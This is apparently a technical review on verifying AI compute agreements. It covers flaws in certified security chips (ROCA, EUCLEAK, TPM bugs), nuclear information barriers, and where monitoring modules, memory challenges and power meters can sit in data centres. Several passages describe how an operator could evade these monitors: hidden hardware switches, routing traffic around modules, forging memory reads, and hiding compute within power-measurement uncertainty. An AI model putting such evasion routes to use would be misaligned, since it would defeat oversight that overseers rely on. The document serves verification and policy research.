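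Finally, the proof software may be wrong, or someone may have tampered with it. Parfait's guarantee depends on two compilers, three proof systems, a solver called Z3 and the program that translates the circuit into logic. Ploix and colleagues relied on a commercial model checker and on their own prototype translator for the specification. Designers try to reduce this risk by keeping the part that accepts or rejects a proof as small as possible, and by publishing the proofs so that others can run them again. Each state could do that on its own computers as often as it liked, whereas a chip that inspectors have dissolved can't be inspected again. However, two runs of Z3 would share any bug in Z3, so using a second, independently written solver would be a better check than running Z3 again.

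## How secure have small certified chips been?

Smart cards, security keys and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) are the existing devices most like a verification module. They are small chips with a few narrow jobs, and independent laboratories test many of them before sale. Their security record is mixed. Since 2017, researchers have broken several chips that held some of the highest security certificates available, and one of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 14 years. The best-known flaws were mistakes in software that the manufacturers had meant to install, so comparing the silicon with its layout would not have exposed them.

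### What these chips do

Smart-card chips sit inside bank cards, passports and identity cards. A security key, such as the YubiKey, is a small device that proves to a website that the key's owner is present. A TPM is usually a separate chip on a computer's motherboard. It stores cryptographic keys, logs the software the computer has started, and signs reports of that log for other parties. These functions are close to the job proposed for a verification module.

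All these chips generate or store a secret key and use it without revealing it, even when an attacker has the device. Engineers call a chip built for this purpose a secure element. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that manufacturers follow a "simpler-is-safer" rule, because a chip with fewer functions gives attackers less to work on and auditors less to check. The same argument supports using a small verification module.

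Secure elements are tiny compared with an accelerator, but they are more complicated than a chip that only computes hashes. The 90 nm SLE78 family from the German manufacturer Infineon has two 16-bit processors, memory encryption and a dedicated circuit for public-key arithmetic. Many of these chips also run Infineon's cryptographic software library, which contained two of the flaws described below.

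### What Common Criteria evaluators examine

Common Criteria is the main international standard for certifying security products. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the product and the security requirements it should meet. An accredited laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) lists functional testing, vulnerability analysis and secure development practices as the main ways of judging a product's security.

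The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and measures how thorough the evaluation is. A plus sign means the evaluation included extra requirements. A separate score called AVA_VAN runs from 1 to 5 and rises with the strength of the attacks the product should withstand. Many smart-card chips have the top AVA_VAN score.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) says that a certificate can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also describes weaknesses in the certification system. The vendor pays the laboratory, and the laboratory's methods and results are often confidential, so nobody else can repeat the work. Vendors may also limit which parts of the product are evaluated. One network camera received a certificate on the assumption that attackers could never connect a malicious device to its local network. At the highest levels, Common Criteria requires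 formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation.

Certification works best when the vendor wants a secure product, since the vendor writes the security target, supplies the evidence and pays for the evaluation. Two rival states could not assume this about the vendors of each other's chips.

### Four flaws in certified chips and shared code

In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's library generated keys for RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, which should be chosen at random. The library built them from a formula, probably to save time, and this made them too predictable. Nemec, Sys and colleagues calculated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a prime in a 512-bit key had only 99 bits of randomness instead of about 256.

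An attacker who had only the public key could therefore work out the private one. Nemec and colleagues estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing for a key of the common 2,048-bit length. They also estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity cards with vulnerable keys. Ten of the 41 laptops they tested had vulnerable TPMs.

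*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) describes a timing leak in some TPMs. The time they took to produce a digital signature varied slightly with secret values, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could recover the signing key. One affected chip, from STMicroelectronics, had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4+. The paper named one certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later matched the vulnerable firmware to six.

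Minerva, a related group of flaws also from 2019, shows how a sound component can become unsafe in another company's product. One certified smart card used another company's certified library, which offered secure functions and faster ones without the same protection. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake.

The TPM flaws of 2023 came from reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard. Manufacturers base their own firmware on this code. The security firm Quarkslab found two memory errors in the code that let a malicious command read or write just outside the memory reserved for the command. Quarkslab's *Two major vulnerabilities found in the TPM2.0* reports that the errors were present in every virtualisation product the firm tested and in hardware TPMs. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Defects in TPM 2.0 Spec Raise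 Alarm*, an attacker with access to the computer could overwrite protected data and run their own code.

EUCLEAK (2024) was another timing leak in Infineon's library, in one step of ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, found that the duration of this step depended on a secret number. An attacker could observe the differences in the chip's electromagnetic emissions and use them to recover the key. The attacker had to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes, with equipment that cost roughly €10,000 to €40,000.

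Roche estimated that the vulnerable library had passed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations since 2010. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci and a smart card, and found strong signs of the same leak in newer Infineon chips. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work by the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack at a client's request.

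| Flaw | Certification | Reach | Time unnoticed | Repair in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017): weak key generation | EAL 5+ | At least tens of millions of devices | At least five years | Usually impossible, but many users could load keys made elsewhere |
| TPM-Fail (2019): timing leak | EAL 4+ for the STMicroelectronics chip | Six certificates for that chip family, plus other TPMs | About a year after the chip's 2018 certificate | Possible through new firmware |
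| TPM reference code (2023): memory errors | Varied, since the code went into many products | Possibly billions of devices | About eight years | Possible where the maker supplied an update |
| EUCLEAK (2024): timing leak | AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and 5 for other chips | Probably every Infineon security chip that runs the library | 14 years | Usually impossible |

The "billions" comes from the Infosecurity Magazine headline *TPM 2.0 Library Vulnerabilities May Affect Billions of IoT Devices* and is a guess at how many devices might contain the code. The eight years start in 2014, when the Trusted Computing Group published the oldest affected revision.

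### Would inspection, proof or a smaller chip have helped?

The evidence that ROCA was a software fault is unusually good. Nemec and colleagues say that the flaw was absent from products whose makers bought the same Infineon chips but wrote their own cryptographic software. EUCLEAK is slightly different because the signal escapes through the hardware's emissions, but the uneven timing comes from the library, and Infineon's remedy was to change the software.

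| Flaw | Layout inspection | Proof about the RTL | Smaller feature set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | No | Only if the proof also covers the software and requires properly random keys | Yes, if the chip never generates RSA keys |
| TPM-Fail | No | Only if the proof also covers the software and its timing | Yes, if the chip never makes this kind of signature |
| TPM reference code | No | Only if the proof also covers the firmware | Yes, if the chip doesn't accept encrypted commands |
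| EUCLEAK | No | Only if the proof also covers the software and every step's timing | Yes, if the chip never uses ECDSA |

Layout inspection would have failed in all four cases because the chips matched their designs, but it could still have let outsiders read any library code built into the layout.

A proof about the processor alone would have missed these flaws too, but one that covers the software and hardware together, as Parfait's does, should rule out the memory errors and many timing leaks. EUCLEAK is harder to rule out, because the proof would have to require each internal step to take the same time whatever the secret. If a designer only made the chip release every signature after the same delay, the output wires would reveal nothing, but the chip's emissions still could.

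The fourth column is the most encouraging for a verification module. A module that only computes hashes would have none of these flaws, and leaving out encrypted commands would remove the function in which Quarkslab found its errors. But a module that reports to a distant verifier probably has to sign its reports, so designers couldn't cut signing to avoid flaws like ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK, which were all in making keys or signatures.

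A treaty would also make some of these flaws more serious. Roche advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, since phishing is a much more common danger and a thief would need physical access, skill and special equipment. A state that hosts verification modules in its own data centre has all three. If it extracted a module's key, it could sign false reports that the verifier would accept as genuine.

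### How common such flaws are

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. Their software collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched the products to the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one recorded vulnerability for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, or 6.8% of the total.

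This figure is almost certainly too low. The software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, so it could not find vulnerabilities for the other 87%. Of the 684, 53% had a vulnerability. That figure is probably too high, because a product is more likely to get an entry in the database after someone has reported a flaw in it. The matching was right about 89% of the time.

Products that were evaluated more thoroughly tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between a product's EAL and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.28. The correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too weak to distinguish from chance. Vendors choose which level to seek, so the lower severity may be partly because more careful companies seek higher levels.

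Neither correlation covers smart cards. Janovsky and colleagues left them out because the database contained only two smart-card vulnerabilities: ROCA, linked to 16 certificates, and a 2021 flaw in chips made by NXP, linked to seven. They explain that the smart-card industry doesn't use the database as its main way of reporting vulnerabilities. The ROCA count is a minimum, since another 119 certificates refer to the 16 vulnerable ones, often because one product contains another.

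The database's count of two flaws in 2023 reflected how little outsiders had looked for and reported flaws, as well as how secure the chips were. In 2024, Roche published a flaw that had been present in certified chips throughout the period in which the database had recorded almost none.

Researchers also tend to choose chips that are widely used or easy to study. NinjaLab studies security keys because they are meant to give strong protection and an attacker can easily get hold of one. To understand the YubiKey, Roche needed a similar chip that he could load with his own keys, and he found one in a smart card on open sale. The ROCA team could measure the damage in Estonia because Estonia let people look up citizens' public keys. Infineon is one of the three largest makers of secure chips, so its products attract more study than most, and the fact that they appear so often in this history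 doesn't show that its rivals' chips are safer.

The same bias may explain why the best-known flaws are in software. Nemec and colleagues found ROCA by analysing keys, without opening a chip or reading any code. Finding an altered cell would have required weeks of delayering and access to a layout that the manufacturer keeps secret. The record is therefore good evidence that software mistakes survive certification, but it doesn't show much about how many hardware trojans do.

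### Why evaluators missed them

If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding EUCLEAK, there was a 98% chance that at least one would find it. None did, so either each evaluation's chance was much smaller than 5% or the evaluations repeated one another. Both are plausible. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations, and an evaluator who has already accepted a piece of code has little reason to examine it again from scratch.

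Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy, arguing that closed designs delay the discovery of flaws and so give manufacturers time to ship more affected devices. They also criticise certification for giving extra credit to products whose details are hard for attackers to obtain. They say Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form, but Roche says the laboratories can read the source code during an evaluation. If that was true of the library's earlier evaluations, experts had access to the source code and still missed the timing leak.

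Open code has a mixed record too. The Trusted Computing Group published its reference code, yet the memory errors survived for years and spread to every company that copied it. The AI-assisted search described in the previous section also found dozens of bugs in open security projects. Publishing code lets people check it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Even without publication, an evaluator might have caught ROCA by generating many keys and testing them for patterns, as Nemec and colleagues did.

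Two rival states would at least have more reason to examine the module closely than a laboratory paid by the vendor. Each could assign its own specialists, who would start by assuming that the other side had hidden something.

### Repair and disclosure

ROCA and EUCLEAK show that flaws in read-only firmware can't be patched, which is a drawback of a design inspectors would otherwise prefer. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, stopped using Infineon's library in firmware released in May 2024, but owners can't update the keys they already have. TPMs with replaceable firmware were easier to repair, but replaceable firmware in a treaty module would let an attacker install a new version after the inspectors had left. For a cheap module with one job, replacing the whole chip may be better, provided the parties inspect and guard the replacements as carefully as the originals.

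Warnings about a flaw may also be slow or misleading. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about ROCA in early February 2017. On 20 June, an Austrian organisation warned all EU members, but according to Janovsky and colleagues the warning named a company that had built products around the chip instead of the chip's maker. The Estonian government did not learn until early September that its cards were affected, shortly before an election with online voting. It blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, and officials had found no sign of misuse, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

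Everyone in that chain had some reason to help Estonia, but a state that discovered a flaw in a treaty module might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The agreement would need to require states to disclose flaws. That duty would be hard to enforce, because nobody can easily prove when a rival's laboratory first noticed a flaw.

### Could a deliberate flaw pass for an accident?

Nemec and colleagues describe ROCA as an inadvertent side effect of making key generation faster. They noticed that the library's method resembled a published one for smart cards, which did not have the flaw, except that the library used a fixed number where the published method picks a random one. An engineer trying to save time could easily make such a change.

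A saboteur could make the same change to key generation deliberately and pass it off as a poor optimisation, and few customers would suspect anything worse. The change was small, the keys worked normally, and certified products carried it for years. An attacker needed no contact with the device and could tell from a public key within microseconds whether the key was vulnerable.

The case for an accident is still stronger. Anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit the flaw, including the enemies of whoever might have planted it, and a careful saboteur would prefer a weakness that only the holder of some secret could use. EUCLEAK also looks like a mistake, because the library already had a protection against this kind of leak, but it was too weak. Both arguments depend on what a sensible saboteur would do, and a clever one might leave a clumsy flaw so that it looks like an accident.

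Some illustrative numbers show why this matters for a treaty. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has sabotaged the module, and that honest designers leave a flaw this serious in 20% of designs. If sabotage always leaves such a flaw, finding one raises the probability of sabotage to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

That probability is too low to justify an accusation, and the rival can blame a careless engineer. If simpler designs, proofs and hostile review cut the rate of honest mistakes to 2%, the same discovery would raise the probability of sabotage to 85%, making it harder to pass off as a mistake.

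The parties could avoid part of the argument by agreeing beforehand to replace the modules and recheck past reports if anyone finds a serious flaw, whatever its cause. That would limit the damage without their having to establish guilt, although a state that had already gained what it wanted from the flaw would lose very little.

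## What did nuclear arms control learn from building simple trusted devices?

Nuclear weapons laboratories have been trying since the late 1980s to build a device that two hostile governments would both trust, a requirement the makers of smart cards and TPMs never faced. The device had to confirm that a warhead was real before its owner dismantled it, without revealing how the warhead was built. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of work nobody had demonstrated a device that both sides would accept.

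### What an information barrier does

Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons. A gamma detector counts the rays at each energy, and this spectrum depends on the amount, type and shape of the nuclear material. Inspectors need this evidence, but the state that owns the warhead (the host) can't show it to them because they could use it to work out parts of the design.

An information barrier is a system that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. The host has to check that nothing else gets out (certification), and the inspectors have to check that the answer comes from the real measurement (authentication). In AI verification, the prover would be the host and the verifier the inspector.

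Some barriers test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the warhead with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Template systems can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the template. Glaser et al. measured a 4.5 kg ball of plutonium in 2017 and reduced its spectrum to a template of 12 numbers. Even 12 such numbers from a real warhead would normally be highly sensitive.

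### Who supplies the hardware

If the host supplies the barrier, the inspectors have little reason to trust it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser said that a host who controlled the weapon, the machine and the room could build a machine "that always gives you a green light". If the inspectors supply the barrier, the host will worry that it records secrets, and may refuse to let them take it home afterwards to examine.

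Buying the equipment in a shop doesn't settle the dispute. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Brotz argues that equipment should count as belonging to whichever side last had sole control of it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, also from Sandia, considers having one side supply the hardware and the other the firmware.

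Another approach is for the inspecting side to supply *n* copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes at

2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)].

With ten copies, the chance that two altered copies both survive is about 2%. But one altered copy may be enough to leak a secret, and its chance of surviving is 2 ÷ *n*, or 20%. Both figures assume that the host would recognise an altered copy when it took one apart.

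### Guarding against a hidden switch

Researchers from the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF and from Sandia worked together on the inspectors' main fear, a hidden switch in the device. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) defines a hidden switch as anything that can selectively change the results. A device with one could pass every test on known samples and then give a false answer on the real warhead. The researchers thought that full documentation would expose a switch in the software but not one in the hardware, because the documents don't show what is in the silicon.

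They therefore assumed that any chip might contain a switch, and tried to stop anyone from activating it. A metal housing would block outside signals. If someone opened it, or if sensors inside picked up a suspicious signal, the processor would reset and erase its data. The result would appear after a fixed delay, because the actual processing time could reveal something about the material's isotopes. They ruled out jamming, since neither side would trust a box with an extra transmitter in it.

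The device was also meant to be easy to examine. It would have no operating system, and its circuit boards would have only two layers, so that people could see every track. Inspectors could test it on known sources and examine its modules before sealing the housing. But the planned analysis required at least 100 million calculations a second, which ruled out a very simple processor.

### The devices that laboratories built

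Kütt and Glaser reviewed the earlier prototypes and found that most of the designers had praised simplicity but had not achieved it. Several prototypes used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer can configure.

| Device | What it measured | Processor | What inspectors would have to authenticate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, Brookhaven, from the late 1980s | Attributes from gamma rays | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom software and commercial converters |
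| AMS/IB, for talks between the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Six attributes from gamma rays and neutrons | Intel 386 and 486 | Five computers, some running Windows |
| NG-AMS, its successor | Similar attributes | A PC processor, with an 8-bit chip for the barrier | Windows XP on the PC |
| TRIS, Sandia | Gamma spectrum against a template | 586-class | Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure |
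| UK–Norway barrier, from 2007 | Cobalt-60 in the first version, the ratio of two plutonium isotopes in the second | 8-bit ATmega2560 in the second version | Published software and circuit diagrams, but modern chips |
| IBX, Princeton, 2015 | Gamma spectrum against a template | 866 MHz ARM processor and an FPGA | Linux and a partly proprietary board |

The UK–Norway project was the first in which a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear state developed a barrier together.

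The Princeton group built IBX on a popular circuit board, the Red Pitaya, to make the device easier to trust. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016) argued in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* that inspectors would benefit from one common, intensively tested platform for many kinds of measurement. The group's next device used much older hardware.

### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

IBX II, the device that Kütt and Glaser described in 2019, uses an Apple IIe home computer. Its MOS 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz. Kütt and Glaser chose this hardware because it is so limited that a hidden function would have little room to work, and because a manufacturer forty years ago is very unlikely to have planted a flaw that could defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed.

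The 6502 also avoids the problem of secret layouts. Enthusiasts photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit, so inspectors have a public reference. The die measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, larger than the 4 mm² module used in earlier estimates, but its 8-micrometre features would span several pixels even in Huang's infrared pictures.

The measurement works as follows:

1. A sodium-iodide crystal produces a flash of light for each gamma ray, and a sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse.
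2. An added card converts the height of each pulse into a number from 0 to 255. The computer counts how often each number occurs until it has 262,144 events, which takes two to three minutes at 2,000 a second.
3. The software finds a known peak from thorium welding rods around the crystal and uses it to correct the energy scale.
4. It combines the 256 channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template.

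The comparison uses a chi-squared test. If *Mᵢ* is the measured count in bin *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count, then

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² ÷ *Tᵢ*.

A bin that should hold 20,000 counts but holds 20,600 adds 18 to the score. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the passing limit at 100, and parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate their own.

In tests of the device with small laboratory sources, the "valid" item was cobalt-60, and the "invalid" item was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. Across 150 measurements of each, the two items' scores separated clearly. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The device's program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of extra memory.

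This is good evidence that a very simple processor can do the job, but weaker evidence of how reliable an inspection would be. Even a perfect score over 150 measurements can't rule out an error rate of 1 or 2%. The template was the average of 150 measurements of the valid item, apparently the same ones the test then scored, which makes the match look slightly better than it would in practice. Real warheads of the same type also differ in age and manufacture, and the pass limit would have to allow for this.

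The count of 4,237 transistors covers only the processor. The inspectors would also have to trust the computer's memory and other chips, the converter on the added card and a ready-made high-voltage supply. Kütt and Glaser say the supply would be easy to rebuild from separate parts. The prototype can also save spectra to a floppy disk, which no host would allow in a real inspection. Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards for the program and the template, because people can see what a punched card contains.

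The age argument also holds only if the chip really is old. Factories still make the 6502, and a cheat could put a modern die with far more transistors into an old package. Kütt and Glaser had not yet checked their chips against the known circuit, but planned to study X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a part's age.

### Where the "no accepted method" quotation comes from

Cankaya uses this history to argue against chips that two rival states would both trust. The draft quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research paper rather than a review. It proposes a way to protect warhead secrets without relying on electronics or software, so the quotation comes from a case for an alternative,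 not a neutral survey of what trusted electronics can do.

The quoted claim still looks right, because the proofs available for small designs don't cover the silicon and no known inspection method catches every alteration. But even without an accepted proof, two states could settle for strong evidence.

The history is also weaker evidence of technical failure than it first appears. US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without measuring a warhead. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and authenticated the counters by doing little more than testing them on a known source. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another. The two sides have never had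 to choose under a treaty between an imperfect barrier and no inspection.

### Measuring a warhead without trusted electronics

Some researchers responded by designing measurements that never record the secret. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested key parts of a protocol that Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed. Its detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they record neutrons without electronics.

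With illustrative numbers, the protocol works like this:

1. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with bubbles. If a genuine warhead should add 300 bubbles at some position, the host preloads 700 there, for a total of 1,000.
2. The inspectors choose which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
3. A neutron source shines through both warheads and adds bubbles to the detectors.
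4. The inspectors count the bubbles. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing about its shape. A fake that adds 400 bubbles at that position brings the count there to 1,100.

A host could preload one set of detectors to match a fake warhead, but the inspectors would have an even chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead, which would give the wrong totals. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand.

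Other versions identify isotopes more directly. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated a system that identifies isotopes by the neutron energies each one absorbs. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that such a system was feasible. The host places a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the inspectors measure the foil and warhead together and can't easily separate their effects.

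Kowitt and colleagues have since reintroduced some electronics. Earlier neutron-resonance systems recorded a whole spectrum digitally, but the new circuit discards everything outside agreed time windows before anyone can record it. It contains about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. The raw detector signal reaches only 15 of them, and a row of lights shows the final count.

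They tried it with highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window but not in the other, so they divided the count in the first window by the count in the second. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. They have not yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The detector, its power supply and the cables lie outside the simple circuit, and the paper doesn't say how to authenticate them.

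*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that template measurements like these are useful only if the template is authentic. If the host passes off a fake as the template, an identical fake will match it.

### What carries over to AI

Both sides must trust much more of IBX II than its small processor, as with a network tap. Kryukov and colleagues' rules about fixed delays, two-layer boards and leaving out the operating system would also suit an AI verification module that reports only hashes.

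Rival states could also start inspecting before they have a finished device. Brotz recommends checking each design stage as it is completed, since a whole system that one side built alone is harder to authenticate. Brotz also suggests that two organisations run blind tests in which one develops equipment and the other tries to inspect it. American and Chinese laboratories could do this with a harmless test chip long before they agreed on a treaty.

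Vintage hardware is far too slow for most of the work. At 2,000 events a second and one byte per event, IBX II handles 2 kilobytes a second, while a single 100-gigabit network link can carry about six million times as much. A 6502 might still be fast enough for an undemanding job, such as comparing two hashes. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit is less flexible than a 6502, since changing its job means physically adjusting or rebuilding it.

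The bigger difference is that a warhead is passive, while the prover programs the accelerator. Kryukov and colleagues could put their device in a metal box to try to block the trigger for a hidden switch. Shielding would not help a network tap, because the tap has to read the prover's traffic and the trigger could be a pattern in that traffic. The warhead device also needs to work for only a few minutes, with both sides watching. An AI module might run for years, which gives the prover many more chances to send the trigger.

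Physical zero-knowledge measurement is hard to apply to data centres too. It compares two objects that stay the same during the test, whereas one accelerator can run a permitted model in the morning and a banned one in the afternoon. Inspectors also have no equivalent of a reference warhead for everything a data centre might compute.

One advantage of digital data over radiation is that anyone can copy it exactly. Two gamma measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly, and the host can't let the inspectors repeat the analysis on their own computers. If a module hashes network traffic, the prover can hash its own copy of the traffic and should get the same hash. Cankaya's design relies on this to let a prover check the verifier's device without trusting the chip inside it.

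## What can a separate module see of an accelerator it does not control?

Two states could agree that a module hashes its data correctly and still learn very little from it. The prover programs the accelerators, owns the building and lays the cables, so it may be able to route data around the module or feed it data that misrepresents the accelerators' work. How easily it can do so depends on where the module sits.

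| Position | What the module can record | What the prover can hide or fake | Fit with existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the accelerator's memory | The model's weights and intermediate results | The contents of the memory, because reads pass through the prover's hardware | Possibly a spare expansion slot |
| On the accelerator's network interface | Everything the accelerator exchanges over the network | Work that stays inside the accelerator, and traffic on direct links to its neighbours | A replacement network card |
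| At the edge of a group of servers or the whole data centre | Prompts, answers, files and administrators' commands | Work whose results stay inside, and messages hidden in ordinary traffic | Optical splitters and programmable chips already on sale |
| On the power supply | Total energy use | The number and type of operations | A meter on the power feed |

### Beside the accelerator's memory

An accelerator keeps the model it is running in fast memory next to the processor, so a module that could read this memory could read the model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest plugging a module into a spare expansion slot, since Nvidia already supports direct reads by other companies' devices. They warn that the reads travel through several components and that a sophisticated prover might forge the data sent back. Nvidia's confidential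 computing mode, which hides a customer's work from the server's owner, also currently blocks such reads. Even if the data were genuine, the module would see the memory only at the moments when it took a reading.

In a memory challenge, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the prover's memory, which should overwrite any hidden model. It then requests a checksum of the data in an order it has only just chosen. If the prover had moved some of the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, it would have to fetch that data back, and the verifier would detect the delay.

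For example, an accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory that reads 4.8 terabytes a second needs at least 40 milliseconds to read all of it. Fetching a tenth of the data over a 400-gigabit network link would take 384 milliseconds. The data has to be truly random, because a prover could store a short formula in place of predictable data and regenerate the data on demand.

The delay is much shorter if the missing data is in a neighbouring accelerator. A direct copper link running at, say, 900 gigabytes a second would deliver that tenth in 21 milliseconds. The verifier would therefore have to challenge every linked accelerator at once. A prover with a faster way to calculate the checksum could also use the time saved to fetch data.

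Cankaya's working draft lists memory wiping as an added defence. The timing difference has not yet been shown to be reliable across a full rack of current accelerators when the prover is trying to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that challenge-response schemes run their probes on the operator's untrusted hardware. A challenge also covers only the memory the verifier knows about. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists undeclared hard drives as one way to evade a wipe, and finding them requires opening the servers.

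### On the network interface

In the version of FlexHEG that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the secure "guarantee processor" sits in the data path, so nothing should reach or leave the accelerator without passing through it. The verifier then doesn't have to trust what happens inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for an interlock because other companies might be able to modify it without the accelerator maker's help.

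An interlock is well placed to detect large training runs because they need many accelerators to exchange data constantly. The guarantee processors could also pool their records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number.

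The prover's simplest attack is to connect something else to the accelerator, which FlexHEG's shared enclosure is meant to prevent. Accelerators in the same server or rack also often have direct copper links that bypass the network card. A single enclosure could hold several accelerators, but the interlock would not monitor data passing between them.

Adding an interlock to existing machines is quicker than building one into new accelerators, but an attacker may be able to detach it more easily. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified ones in frontier development, from when the manufacturer starts work.

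### On the power supply

A meter on the power cable doesn't rely on the accelerator's electronics at all. Every operation uses energy, so the total ought to show how much computing took place. The difficulty is that some operations cost far more than others. Kimpson and colleagues split the energy used over a period into three parts:

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀.

*C*₁ is the number of declared operations and *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and *E*₀ is all other energy use, such as idle current and cooling. The verifier knows only *E* and the declared *C*₁, so it has to allow for the possibility that an honest prover used a lot of energy on the declared work. A cheating prover does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the difference for hidden work.

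The energy figures here come from measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the power used by the declared work is uncertain by 143 watts. Variation in the overhead adds 41 watts, bringing the total uncertainty to 184 watts. Hidden operations in a less precise number format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second, more than the machine's full capacity of 312 trillion in the declared format.

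The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the accelerator's declared-format capacity. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the prover can use every advantage at once, and the lowest-energy hidden operations the team measured were on zeros, which compute nothing useful. In an attack the team ran, hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity while the total energy matched that of an honest run.

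More information narrows the range considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the real AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
| The accelerator was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 |

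Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The second row depends on observing the accelerator's clock, and no method of doing that is ready to deploy, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually pick up the clock speed. Without that observation, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1.

The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran. Baker and colleagues describe how a prover could inflate its declaration, for instance by submitting code with useless calculations and then skipping them, which would free energy for hidden work. The figures come from one model of accelerator, and from its own energy counter instead of an outside meter. Nobody has extended the bound to a whole data centre, but 5.9% of 100,000 accelerators would be 5,900. Power readings look more useful as a check on other evidence than as the main evidence.

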